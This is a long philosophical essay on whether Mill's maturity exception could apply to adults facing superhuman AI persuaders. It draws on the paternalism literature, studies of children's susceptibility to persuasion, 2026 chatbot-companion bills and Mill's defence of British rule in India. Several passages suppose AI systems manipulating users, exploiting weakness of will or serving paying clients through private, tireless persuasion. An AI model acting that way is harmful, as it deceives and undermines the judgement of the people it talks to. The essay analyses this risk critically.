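# Mill's exception for immature minds and human beings facing superhuman persuaders

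## What Mill's exception says and what it was for

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to other people, and never merely for that person's own good. Philosophers call this rule the liberty principle or the harm principle. Mill's maturity exception limits the rule to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children and also whole societies that he thought could not yet improve themselves by discussion.

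Mill's exception bears on what happens to adults' claim to liberty if machines become far better at persuading them than any human is, a question Mill had no reason to ask. A superhuman persuader is an AI system that changes beliefs or choices more effectively than the best human persuaders. Its advantage may be small and limited to one task. A shop's chatbot that sells more extended warranties than the shop's best salesperson is superhuman at selling warranties, and perhaps at nothing else. A system that could change almost anyone's mind on almost any subject would have a large and general advantage, and adults dealing with it might look much like children dealing with adults. Whether Mill's exception would then cover them depends on what he meant by maturity, which he described in several ways.

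### The principle and the passage that limits it

Mill's liberty principle limits the use of both legal penalties and "the moral coercion of public opinion". A person's own good, he writes, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for using either. The principle protects conduct that affects only the person, and conduct that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Because the consent must be "undeceived", the principle never protected agreements obtained by trickery.

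The principle rejects paternalism, which means interfering with someone against their will, or without their consent, for their own good. For example, a man acts paternalistically if he throws away his brother's cigarettes to help him live longer.

Mill argues from utility, which he takes broadly to include people's long-term interest in developing, without appealing to abstract right. He thinks each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own circumstances best, so when the public interferes, it will probably interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, points out that these arguments count only against paternalism that fails. They give no reason to object to a guardian who really knows better and whose orders help, and the makers of a superhuman adviser might claim that it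 fits this description. Brink finds a stronger argument in Mill's belief that choosing and reflecting for oneself is a large part of living well. If so, taking a choice away from someone able to make it damages the good that the paternalist hopes to deliver.

The stronger argument also explains the exception's purpose. If liberty matters because people use it to deliberate and develop, it is of little use to those who cannot yet deliberate. In Brink's terms, they lack sufficient rational development or "normative competence", roughly the ability to weigh reasons and act on them.

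Mill first excludes young people below the legal age from his principle of liberty. He says that anyone "still in a state to require being taken care of by others" needs protection against their own actions as well as against injury from outside. He excludes societies he called backward for the same reason, and he also used that category to defend British rule in India. He then states generally that liberty does not apply until people have become "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Once conviction or persuasion can guide them to their own improvement, nobody may compel them for their own good. Mill adds that every nation his essay concerns reached that point long ago.

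Mill treats openness to persuasion as the sign that people have matured. But a population that an AI system could persuade of anything would be extremely open to persuasion, and we wouldn't call it mature. Mill's test therefore depends heavily on the requirement that persuasion lead people to "their own improvement".

### How the later chapters put the standard

In Chapter IV, on the limits of society's authority, Mill grants "perfect freedom" to act where everyone affected is "of full age, and the ordinary amount of understanding". He then raises his critics' objection that, since society protects children from themselves, it should also protect adults who are "equally incapable of self-government". Without denying that such adults exist, Mill replies that society had complete power over them throughout childhood, and has itself to blame if it lets many of them grow up "mere children, incapable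 of being acted on by rational consideration of distant motives". In his view, it may not make up for a bad upbringing by ordering adults about.

That reply depends on society having had time to teach people what they lack. Society can fairly take the blame for failing to teach them foresight, because it had their whole childhood to do so. Today's adults had no schooling that prepared them for a persuader much better than any human, and it is unclear whether any schooling could have.

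In chapter V, Mill comes closer to saying what would change his mind. He discusses proposals to limit workers' temptation to drink by cutting the number of beer-houses, and objects that this treats the labouring classes as children or savages. He says nobody who values freedom could accept such treatment unless every effort to educate the workers for freedom had failed and someone had "definitively proved" that they could be governed only as children. This places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat adults as minors.

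Chapter V also contains the essay's best-known example, in which a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. An officer or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reasons for crossing are worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. Mill makes exceptions for a child, a delirious person, or anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty", whom others may hold back.

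The excited walker may be a mature adult who needs stopping for ten minutes. He does not become anyone's ward, and others may hold him only until he calms down. Mill similarly allows the law to require labels on poisons, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what he is holding, but he thinks requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would hinder legitimate uses.

Later writers use the bridge example to explain soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed, involuntary or made without competence. Grabbing the arm of a pedestrian who has stepped in front of a bus while reading her phone is soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices. If the brother with the cigarettes knows exactly what smoking does and wants to go on, throwing them away is hard paternalism. Definitions of soft paternalism differ. Arneson (1998), in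 *Paternalism*, describes it as permitting interference only where the person did not choose the act in a substantially voluntary way. The stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism allows the state to interfere only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In the entry's version of the bridge example, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him. Under the strict definition, bystanders may hold him until they know that he understands the danger, and must then let him go.

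Competence, the remaining term in that definition, is the mental capacity that gives a person the right to decide a matter for themselves. It varies from one matter to another, so an elderly man may be competent to choose his meals and visitors but not to manage his investments. Szerletics, in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, argues that capacity also comes in degrees, which makes any cut-off partly arbitrary, and that it rises and falls with the support people get from those around them. He thinks Mill partly recognized this, and that the usual picture of Mill as a soft paternalist is too simple.

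### Three readings of maturity

These texts support three different ideas of what maturity is, and Mill never chose between them.

On the ordinary-understanding reading, the phrase from chapter IV is the standard, and anyone of full age with a normal mind meets it. Mill meant the bar to be low. He held that on any question that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are "totally incapable of judging of it" and the hundredth is better only by comparison, yet he did not propose guardians for the ninety-nine. Szerletics collects similar phrases from elsewhere in the essay, such as a "tolerable amount of common sense and experience", and notes that Mill refused to treat a foolish choice as evidence of incapacity. Mill thought that English juries were too ready to take eccentric habits as proof of insanity, and he feared that harmless people could lose control of their property as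 a result.

On this reading, a superhuman persuader threatens very little, because the standard concerns the person's own faculties, and meeting a better arguer does not weaken them. But a persuader could weaken them in two other ways. A system that worked by keeping people agitated or absorbed could temporarily put them in the position of the excited man at the bridge. A system that taught people over years to attend only to the next small reward might wear down their response to distant motives. The second would be a real loss of capacity, but someone would have to show that it had happened.

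The improvement reading takes its test from chapter I, where Mill treats people as mature when discussion makes them better. In chapter II he explains that discussion improves people because their errors are "corrigible". They correct their mistakes through experience and by arguing over what the experience means, and their judgement deserves trust only while the means of correcting it stay "constantly at hand". Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, calls this corrigibility the key to Mill's argument. On the improvement reading, maturity depends partly on surroundings, because a person with a sound mind may live in a place where errors no longer get corrected.

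The threat here could be serious, but how serious depends on what kind of advantage the persuader has. If it can make false claims as convincing as true ones, people can't tell from being convinced whether they have learned something. The process Mill relied on has then broken down, even though everyone still has ordinary understanding. If instead it beats human persuaders only when it has the facts on its side, people would improve by discussion faster than they ever have, and Mill's condition would hold better than it did in 1859.

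The equality reading depends on the word "equal" in "free and equal discussion", which Mill did not explain. If he meant that the people talking must be roughly equal in skill, a superhuman persuader breaks the condition by definition, and breaks it more completely the larger and more general its advantage. But equality of skill is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Mill began Greek at three and the systematic study of political economy at thirteen, as Brink recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and few of his readers could have matched him in argument. He more likely meant equal standing, where each party may speak, answer back and refuse to be convinced, and neither can give the other orders. The next sentence of the essay supports this, because there Mill contrasts free and equal discussion with "implicit obedience" to a ruler. On this reading, a machine does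 not break the condition merely by arguing well.

Mill still worried about lopsided contests. He thought abusive language did most harm when people used it against the "comparatively defenceless", and he listed "unfair or ungenerous use of advantages" among the wrongs against others that society may condemn and, in grave cases, punish. A gap in skill between two parties does not settle which of them society should restrain. When Mill considers someone who exploits an advantage, he restrains the exploiter and leaves the weaker party free. So even a reader who accepts the strong form of the equality reading would have to argue further to show that the weaker party needs a guardian.

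### Why persuasion leaves liberty intact

Mill says that if a man is about to do something foolish that harms only himself, others have good reason to remonstrate with him, reason with him, persuade him or entreat him. They may press advice on him that he hasn't asked for, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for ignoring it, because "he himself is the final judge". Persuasion works only through the listener's own agreement and carries no penalty if he refuses.

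In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) sees two different objections to paternalism mixed together in this passage. One is that it interferes with a person's freedom to act. The other is that it moves the person by something other than reasons, and so puts the paternalist's judgement in place of his. Cholbi prefers the second, which explains why giving reasons usually avoids this objection. Offering someone a reason shows at least a little confidence that he can assess it, though that confidence may be hollow. Cholbi takes from George Tsai the case of someone who floods another person with relevant reasons while subtly pressing him to decide quickly. Even if every reason is a good one, the listener never gets the chance to work out for himself what they add up to. The case is a useful warning about fast and tireless persuaders, who could do this without lying.

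Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by offering reasons they can assess. A shopping site manipulates customers when its countdown to the end of an offer restarts each time they reload the page. Mill has no single word for manipulation, but he called sophistry, the suppression of facts and the misrepresentation of opponents the gravest offences in debate. He also thought the law should leave these offences alone, because people commit them in "perfect good faith" all the time and it is rarely possible to say with confidence who deserves blame. That reasoning fits people who believe their own bad arguments much better than it fits a system whose developer has measured which bad arguments work.

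It is debatable how much of this Mill's defence of free speech covers. Blasi holds that the absolute protection in chapter II belongs only to "thought and discussion", which is narrower than speech. He quotes Piers Norris Turner's account of Millian discussion as joint, reasoned engagement under norms of truth and fair play. Other communication gets the ordinary protection of the liberty principle, so society may restrict it when it harms people and the restriction does more good than harm. Mill's example is the claim that corn dealers starve the poor. A newspaper may print it, but the law may punish a speaker who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Blasi puts disinformation outside the absolutely protected area, and machine manipulation would presumably fall outside it too. For persuasion within that area, he thinks Mill would rather rely on the character of audiences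 than shield them.

Mill's tolerance assumes that the persuader is another human being who knows less about the listener's life than the listener does. Mill says that the most ordinary man or woman has knowledge of their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Mill also assumes that the persuader wishes the listener well, or at least means what he says (Mill hesitated over people who make a living by promoting what the state considers an evil), and that the persuader has opponents. He relied heavily on this last assumption, writing that "there is always hope when people are forced to listen to both sides" and that errors harden when they hear only one. He could tolerate very skilful persuaders as long as these assumptions held. A superhuman persuader might have a fuller record of a listener's habits than the listener can remember, serve a paying client, and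 talk to each person privately, where no opponent could hear and reply.

Mill's own practice was more complicated. McCabe (2014), in *John Stuart Mill's Philosophy of Persuasion*, describes how Mill learned from his father, James Mill, to repeat a sound argument until people had to assent to it, and to train them to connect right conduct with pleasure and wrong conduct with pain. He gave up both methods after a breakdown in the winter of 1826–27. Training gave people opinions that were not their own and that did not survive analysis. Debate made people more stubborn, because changing one's mind felt like losing. Instead, he started from whatever was right in a person's existing views and led them on in small steps, and he held back opinions that readers were not ready for. For instance, he favoured divorce in a private essay but kept quiet about it in *The Subjection of Women*. McCabe defends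 this approach as honest, though other scholars have accused Mill of dissembling.

It is also uncomfortably close to what a well-designed AI persuader would do, which is to find out what the listener believes and reveal only enough to move him one step. On Mill's terms, the difference would have to be whether the opinion the listener ends up with is really his own. McCabe shows, from a piece Mill wrote in 1833, that Mill cared more about this than about whether the opinion was correct. Anyone who wants to use Mill against machine persuasion therefore needs some way other than counting changed minds to distinguish an opinion that people have reached themselves from one that someone else has given them.

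### Resemblance, control and guardianship

The worry about superhuman persuaders combines three questions. The first is whether adults would come to resemble minors. If they would, we would still have to ask whether the resemblance would justify controlling what adults hear and, if so, who could be their guardian.

Whether people facing a superhuman persuader resemble the immature minds in Mill's exception depends on what maturity means, how large and general the persuader's advantage is, and whether that advantage holds for falsehoods as well as truths. For Mill, resemblance alone would not justify controlling them. In his reply to critics in chapter IV, he granted that some adults might be as incapable as children but still denied society the right to command them.

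Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry or evidence, without their consent, so that they form better beliefs. A woman practises it when she secretly blocks a health-rumour site on her father's computer so that he will stop believing what he reads there. Cholbi counts even silence as paternalism when someone withholds information for another person's benefit. In his main example, a recovered alcoholic wants her grown child not to drink. Cholbi judges it a deeper intrusion for her to exaggerate the dangers of alcohol than to hide an invitation to the bar from a child who has already decided not to drink. The exaggeration interferes with the decision itself, while hiding the invitation only takes over part of the job of sticking to it. Controlling what adults hear would usually be the deeper kind of intrusion. Mill flatly opposed such control by governments, and denied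 that even a government acting with the people's full support had the right to silence an opinion, since whoever does so assumes "infallibility".

There are milder options, however. Punishing a persuader who deceives people prevents one party from harming another, so it is not paternalism towards the people deceived. Cohen-Almagor's *Between Autonomy and State Regulation* also notes that Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy*, distinguishes government commands from advice or published information that leaves people free. Commands need a much stronger justification, so a ban on listening to AI persuaders would be harder to justify than a public warning service, which only gives advice.

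The question of guardianship is the strangest of the three. A guardian has authority to make some or all decisions for another person, the ward. Mill held that each mature person is "the proper guardian" of his own health, mental as well as bodily. In the cases he excluded, the guardian was always a human being who supposedly had the maturity the ward lacked. If a superhuman persuader made every adult immature, no such human being would be left. Officials who decided what others could safely hear would be as easy to persuade as everyone else, unless they had special protection. The remaining candidate is another AI system, which would need authority over people who could not check its judgement. On Mill's view, adults could not sign themselves over to it permanently either. He would not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, since the man gives up all future use of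 the liberty that was the reason for letting him choose.

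## Children: why minority exists and how it ends

Mill thought it "hardly necessary" to say that the liberty principle leaves out children, but later philosophers have found the exclusion hard to justify. This difficulty matters for the worry about superhuman persuaders, because anyone who says that adults would become like minors needs to know what about minors justifies restricting them.

Children live under severe restrictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on children's rights, children in most jurisdictions may not vote, marry, buy alcohol or take paid work. Parents also largely decide what their children eat, whom they see, which religion they practise and when they go to bed.

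### Reasons for denying children full liberty

The most common reason for minority is children's weak foresight. Mill argues that adults are the best judges of their own interests. Franklin-Hall (2013) explains in *On Becoming an Adult* that the same reasoning supports interfering with children, who stand to gain from it because they know little of the world or of themselves.

This explains why paternalism helps children more often than it helps adults, but not why we leave alone an adult whose foresight is just as weak as a child's. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, imagines two adults and two children whose diet will make them ill. One adult and one child would change their diet after reading a web page, and the other two would change only under mild coercion. If capacity were what counted, the authorities should coerce the adult and the child who need it and leave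 the capable child alone. Many people would resist that conclusion. We also let adults refuse treatment that their doctors consider essential, so the right to refuse can't depend on adults choosing well.

Children's unsettled values are a different reason for treating them as minors. Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood*, separates the argument that children choose badly from the argument that their choices are not yet fully their own. She develops the second argument in Kantian terms. A child has not yet formed stable principles for accepting or rejecting her impulses, and she tries out ways of being a person through play. A parent who overrules her is therefore not overriding a settled will.

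But it is unclear how many adults have a settled will in this sense, and a standard demanding enough to exclude sixteen-year-olds would also exclude many adults. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism Towards Children*, argues that from about the age of seven most children's wills work much as adults' do, though children are less prudent, and that adults' preferences shift with their surroundings more than adults realize. Godwin cites a twenty-year study of moral reasoning by Anne Colby, Lawrence Kohlberg and colleagues. By the age of 36, only 62% of their subjects reasoned in terms of upholding society's fixed rules, and fewer than 10% ever reached the stage of reasoning from more general principles.

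Children are also dependent. Almost everything a small child does affects the people looking after her, as Grill points out, so she has hardly any of the purely private life that Mill wanted to protect. That gives parents reasons of their own to make rules (a bedtime lets them sleep), but such rules don't imply anything about her judgement. Adults who depend on others usually keep their liberty; a man who lives on his wife's salary, for example, still decides what he reads.

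The remaining reason is that children will grow up. Amy Gutmann's *Children, Paternalism, and Education* (1980) starts from a problem for liberals, who are reluctant to say what is good for a person apart from what that person wants. She answers that some goods will be useful to children as adults whatever they decide to pursue, above all an education that lets them choose between ways of life. Parents and schools hold their authority on behalf of the future adult, and they misuse it if they close off that adult's choices. Mill had a similar limit in mind. He wanted the state to require education, but he called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another".

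Franklin-Hall argues that being at the start of life matters even when a teenager is as competent as an adult. Liberal societies set a low standard of competence for adult liberty so that nearly everyone meets it, but they expect schools to teach far more. Teenagers meet that standard years before they finish their education, so if competence alone ended paternalism, parents and schools would have to give up their authority before that education was complete.

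He resolves the problem by considering a whole life. He thinks people are owed the chance to decide which roles, projects and values their lives will be built around. An early delay of a few years doesn't take that chance away, provided everyone knows that full authority will come automatically. A teenager has not yet built a life that the delay could interrupt, whereas the same rules would disrupt a forty-year-old woman's marriage, job and plans. A parent may therefore be stricter with a sixteen-year-old than with a twenty-two-year-old, even while admitting that the younger one is more mature.

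Franklin-Hall permits restricting a young person only if the restriction is likely to benefit them and leaves them an adequate range of options for later. Parents may stop a boy from leaving school to become an athlete, but forcing a girl to carry a pregnancy to term would apparently be wrong. The period of restriction also can't last so long that it uses up the years for starting a family. He allows that for people who lived as long as Methuselah, the apprenticeship might last one or two hundred years before it ended.

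### Why the law uses an age line

If maturity varies so much, the law could test people individually. Defenders of a fixed age of majority reply that testing would be cumbersome, unreliable and easy to abuse. But under a fixed age, the law treats a sixteen-year-old who plans her life sensibly as a minor and a nineteen-year-old who cannot plan a week as an adult.

These errors are common. Franklin-Hall quotes the psychologist David Moshman, who knew of no form or level of knowledge that is routine among adults but rare among adolescents. After age twelve, people differ enormously, and age accounts for "surprisingly little" of the difference. Liberals would not accept race or sex as a stand-in for competence if the correlation were this weak. Godwin adds that governments can assess people individually when they want to. They test would-be drivers, and courts hold a hearing before placing an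 adult under a guardian.

Brain science does not provide a better cutoff for adulthood. The brain goes on maturing into the mid-twenties, and Franklin-Hall notes that nobody proposes using brain scans to judge whether old people are competent. He concludes that the age of majority is largely a convention, and that each society should choose the age that best brings its young people into adult life. The maturity of a typical eighteen-year-old may help a society choose that age, but no individual has to demonstrate that maturity.

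The strongest argument for the age line is that everyone who reaches it becomes an adult without having to pass a test. A maturity test would need an examiner, who could raise the pass mark or mistake unusual opinions for poor judgement, as Mill accused juries of doing in insanity cases. A test would be fairer to children who mature early, but it would also give someone the power to keep people minors indefinitely.

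### Children as targets of persuasion

Moshman's conclusion is about reasoning in general. But children differ from adults in how they deal with people who want to change their minds, and younger children differ from older ones.

Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Children's Understanding of the Selling Versus Persuasive Intent of Junk Food Advertising*, showed a McDonald's television commercial to 594 children aged 4 to 12 in Perth, Australia, and used pictures and small group discussions to ask what it was for. By the age of seven or eight, most children could say that the advertiser wanted to sell something, and by eleven or twelve, 90% could. Many children who knew this did not understand that the commercial was also meant to influence what they wanted. Even in the oldest group, only 40% understood that.

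Younger children can also come to report things that never happened. *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (Leichtman and Ceci, 1995) describes a study of 176 children aged 3 to 6. A stranger called Sam Stone visited their nursery for about two minutes and damaged nothing. Some of the children had heard stories beforehand about his clumsiness, and over the following weeks interviewers asked them leading questions about a torn book and a dirty teddy bear. When a new interviewer then asked about the damage, 72% of the three- and four-year-olds in this group said that Sam had done at least one of these things, and 21% still said so after a gentle challenge. Among children of the same age who had heard no stories and no leading questions, about 10% accused him. The five- and six-year-olds were less easily misled. The effect needed weeks of repetition from trusted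 adults, a method that a patient persuader could also use.

By their mid-teens, adolescents reason almost as well as adults in calm conditions. Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. Scores on tasks such as remembering and producing words levelled off at around sixteen, but scores on measures of self-restraint, such as impulse control, kept improving past eighteen.

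The difference shows when other people are watching. In *Peer Influence on Risk Taking, Risk Preference, and Risky Decision Making in Adolescence and Adulthood*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game in which they gained by driving on after the traffic light turned yellow but risked a crash. Some played alone and others with two friends their own age present. The presence of friends roughly doubled risk-taking among players aged 13 to 16, raised it by about half among those aged 18 to 22, and made no difference to those aged 24 and over. A video game is very different from real driving, and Franklin-Hall cites a study of perceived risk that found adolescents more cautious than young adults. Still, the experiments suggest that a sixteen-year-old who could weigh an argument properly on paper may not manage it while someone is exciting her or making her want to belong,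 much as excitement briefly impaired the judgment of Mill's man at the bridge.

### Current rules on AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that companies design to act as friends, confidants or romantic partners, so they are well suited to exciting people and making them want to belong. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at thirteen and died by suicide within a year. By August 2026, American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

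New York's bill, among the strictest, forbids companies to offer companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and lets the state's attorney general fine them up to $25,000 per violation. Legislators gave it final passage unanimously in June 2026, leaving the decision to the governor, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is milder. It requires companion services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the services must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

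The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, each companion would also have to tell every user, including adults, that it is not human and has no professional credentials. Companies would face new criminal penalties, including for chatbots that urge minors to harm themselves.

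The bill had committee approval, but it could not become law until both chambers agreed on one text. The House passed its own child safety package in late June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) judged that differences with the Senate's versions left the outcome unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* expected them to clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless".

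The GUARD Act, then, bans AI companions for children and requires a label for adults, much like the label Mill would have put on poisons. The exemption for adults doesn't have to assume that they can resist an AI companion. Godwin points out that many people believe most adults can't keep their smoking down to a harmless level, but still think the law should let adults, but not children, smoke, because they believe adults have a right to make that mistake.

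Adults lose something under these bills, because a company can't keep children out without checking who is an adult. Ambrose counts age verification among the ineffective measures that legislators have carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards to blanket bans. The bills' effect also depends heavily on how they define a companion. McQue reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products, and a general-purpose assistant may be just as able as a companion to win a teenager's trust.

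The bans have one clear merit by Franklin-Hall's standard, because they end for everyone at eighteen. They do less well at preparing children for adulthood. Parents usually teach children about money by letting them handle some of it, but a young woman who is barred from AI companions until she turns eighteen, and may then use any of them, has had no supervised practice.

### Children before adults, adults before machines

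Adults are better than children at understanding that someone is trying to persuade them. A four-year-old can't grasp what a commercial is for, however often her parents explain, while any adult can learn that a chatbot may be trying to sell him something. But he can know this in general without knowing which sentence is meant to sell. The disclosure in the GUARD Act would cover what the companion is but not what its maker wants from the conversation. An adult given only that disclosure could be in roughly the same position as Carter's eleven-year-olds, who knew there was a seller but not how the seller was influencing what they wanted.

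A child usually relies on one adult to check what another tells her. If her uncle says that the shops have run out of sweets, she can ask her mother, who knows as much as he does and is on her side. Adults can consult experts, newspapers and courts, and they can set up new institutions when the old ones fail. Those checks would work against a persuader that was better than people only at selling insurance. But a persuader that was better than everyone at everything might mislead the expert as easily as the person asking, and another AI system would be a useful second opinion only if it did not share the persuader's aims or errors.

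Resistance to persuasion depends partly on control over the encounter. Small children cannot leave the nursery when the questions become leading, whereas an adult can close the window, sleep on a decision, or make a rule never to buy anything on the day he hears of it. But deciding well is different from carrying out the decision, a distinction Godwin drew. Someone may see clearly that an AI companion is bad for him and still open it again that evening, and a persuader could exploit that weakness without winning an argument. Experiments are needed to show how well current systems do against expert human persuaders, but an adult's ability to walk away may matter more than his skill in debate.

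Children learn from mistakes because the mistakes are usually small and somebody points them out. A boy who swaps his bicycle for a magic stone soon finds out that he was fooled. Adults learn in the same way when the consequences are visible, as with a bad investment, but much more slowly when they hold a false belief about a distant war or a political candidate, which may never harm them in a way they can trace to it. Mill trusted human judgement because people can correct their errors. But a persuader's maker can learn from millions of conversations, so it might correct its errors faster than the people being persuaded correct theirs.

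The comparison with children fails most clearly because children outgrow their condition. A child develops quickly while her parents hardly change, so the gap between them mostly closes after about eighteen years. For an adult facing AI systems that keep improving, the gap would widen. None of the conditions that made Franklin-Hall's moratorium acceptable would hold. Restrictions would interrupt the adult in the middle of his life, nobody could tell him when they would end, and he would not be preparing for an authority he was sure to gain.

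This removes the best reason for guardianship and leaves the weaker ones. Weak foresight and unsettled values are common among adults, and we don't treat those adults as minors. A larger gap between people and those who could decide for them would change this only if competence depended on the size of that gap, rather than on reaching a fixed level.

*Disabling Intervention* (McDonough and Taylor, 2021) describes how schools treat students labelled as intellectually disabled as permanently "unfinished adults". Schools plan for these students to have guardians, often leave out citizenship education, and limit or omit sex education. The students then lack the knowledge they need to run their own lives, which seems to confirm the original judgement. The same could happen to a population shielded from persuasive machines for its own good, because it would get no practice in dealing with them.

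A temporary restriction would be easier to defend. Suppose a government kept a new kind of persuader off the market for two years while schools and employers taught people how it worked. The ban would resemble minority in the most important respect, because it would have an end date and a purpose that people could check. If the government renewed the ban every two years because the machines had improved again, it would be much harder to defend.

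### Is the line between child and adult a mistake?

All of this assumes that adults are independent in a way that children are not. Stanley (2017), in *John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy*, denies this, arguing that the discipline and socialization of childhood leave people unable to achieve the kind of autonomy that Mill prescribes for adults. She prefers a relational idea of autonomy, on which people govern themselves through their relationships with others. We should therefore neither flatly deny liberty to children nor treat complete independence as the ideal for adults.

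If she is right, the worry about superhuman persuaders wrongly assumes that adults are independent until a machine shapes their opinions. Adults have always taken most of their beliefs from parents, teachers, friends and newspapers.

The best reply accepts most of this but keeps the line between minors and adults. The age of majority settles who has the final say, and a person can have the final say while depending on others for nearly everything she knows. A woman who follows the advice of her doctor, sister and priest is still free to ignore it. Franklin-Hall's account requires a period of growing freedom that ends for everybody, but not a sharp difference in ability between a seventeen-year-old and a nineteen-year-old. This also leaves room for Stanley's proposal to give children some liberty earlier. Mill didn't require adults to be very independent in practice either, since he asked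 only for an ordinary amount of understanding.

The reply is weaker on the question of whose opinions people end up with. If a strict upbringing can leave a man with beliefs he never really chose, it is hard to say that a persuasive machine does something entirely new to him. But the two influences can differ in whether they leave him able to revise those beliefs later. A girl brought up in her parents' church can leave it at twenty, and many do, partly because their parents taught them to read and eventually stopped supervising what they read. An AI companion could keep talking to her every day indefinitely, adjusting its arguments whenever she began to doubt.

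## Colonial India: when whole populations were called immature

Mill described the societies he left out of the liberty principle as still in their "nonage", the legal term for the years before adulthood. He applied the label to whole societies, so their members could not outgrow it as children do. A fifty-year-old judge in Bengal counted as immature along with his grandson.

Mill set two conditions for ruling such people despotically, that is, without their consent. The ruler must aim to improve them, and his methods must achieve that improvement. Nobody can know whether a ruler meets the second condition until he has governed for some time.

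### Mill and the East India Company

Mill knew India through his job. The East India Company, a London trading company that governed Britain's territories in India, hired him as a clerk in May 1823, when he was seventeen. He worked under his father at first and stayed until 1858. According to Martin Moir's introduction to Mill's *Writings on India* (1990), shareholders elected 24 directors, who governed India by letter, and a government department called the Board of Control could change any letter before it went out. Mill drafted these letters. For most of his career he handled relations with the Native States, whose Indian princes kept their thrones under British supervision, and in his last two years he ran the office.

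Vinay Lal (1998), in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos*, complains that biographers have been reluctant to ask what these 35 years meant for Mill's views on liberty. Mill's father got him the post, and he valued an income that left him time to write. Because his salary came from the guardianship he was defending, he had a stake in the matter, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

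In 1857 the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied, and ministers proposed to govern India directly. Mill wrote the Company's petition against the plan. Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858, and in 1861 Mill turned his defence of that rule into a general theory in *Considerations on Representative Government*.

### The case for ruling India without consent

In that book Mill sorts societies into stages and judges a government mainly by whether it helps its people reach the next one. In his view, people who have never had a settled authority must learn to obey, and people who obey only direct orders must learn to follow general rules. For the second group he recommends a "government of leading-strings", named after the cords adults used to hold up toddlers. Such a government has force available but rarely uses it, and it lets people manage much of their own work. Mill accepts leading-strings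 only as a way of "gradually training the people to walk alone".

Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, reconstruct the later stages of the programme, in which the despot would train his subjects to replace him. Peasants with secure land at fixed rents would learn foresight, because they could keep whatever they saved. The despot would then encourage his subjects to resist local tyrants and to think of themselves as a nation. Finally, he would invite their representatives to advise him, but not yet to govern.

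The case for foreign rulers comes near the end of the book. Mill, in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, wants career officials who go out young, start at the bottom and answer to a permanent body like the Company. He thinks a cabinet minister would do the job badly, because he would be thinking about English politics and would soon leave office. Rulers who do not even aim at improvement are, for Mill, "selfish usurpers". Applied to India, his whole argument runs roughly as follows:

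1. People have a claim to liberty only once they can improve by free and equal discussion.
2. The people of India have not reached that point.
3. They are unlikely to reach it by themselves, because good native despots are rare and their work may die with them.
4. A more advanced country can supply one good ruler after another, if it relies on trained officials who gain little from governing badly.
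5. Such officials will in fact improve the people and prepare them to govern themselves.
6. Britain may therefore rule India without its people's consent until they are ready.

### The argument against the record

Even if liberty is useless to people who cannot improve by discussion, individuals differ in that ability. The political theorist Uday Singh Mehta, whom Chiu and Taylor quote, objects that Mill let "collective histories" settle what rights each person had. Mill could have avoided this, because he had a way of testing individuals. In 1852 he told a parliamentary committee that open competition would be the best way to fill places in the Company's civil service, whatever the candidates' schooling or "condition of life". But when the committee asked about admitting Indians to that service, he preferred to appoint qualified Indians to particular posts outside it. Members of the service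 expected to rise to the highest positions, and he thought it more "invidious" to stop an Indian halfway than to keep him out.

His evidence to the same committee also makes it hard to believe that Indians could not learn from discussion. In Bengal and Agra, Indian judges already heard almost all court cases at first instance, subject to appeal to Europeans. Other Indians worked as deputy collectors in the revenue branch, on which Mill thought the country's prosperity most depended. One deputy collector inherited the throne of Rampur and immediately introduced improvements he had learned in British service. Mill told the story to show how good the posts were, but it also shows a man guiding his own improvement by what he had learned, which is close to Mill's definition of maturity.

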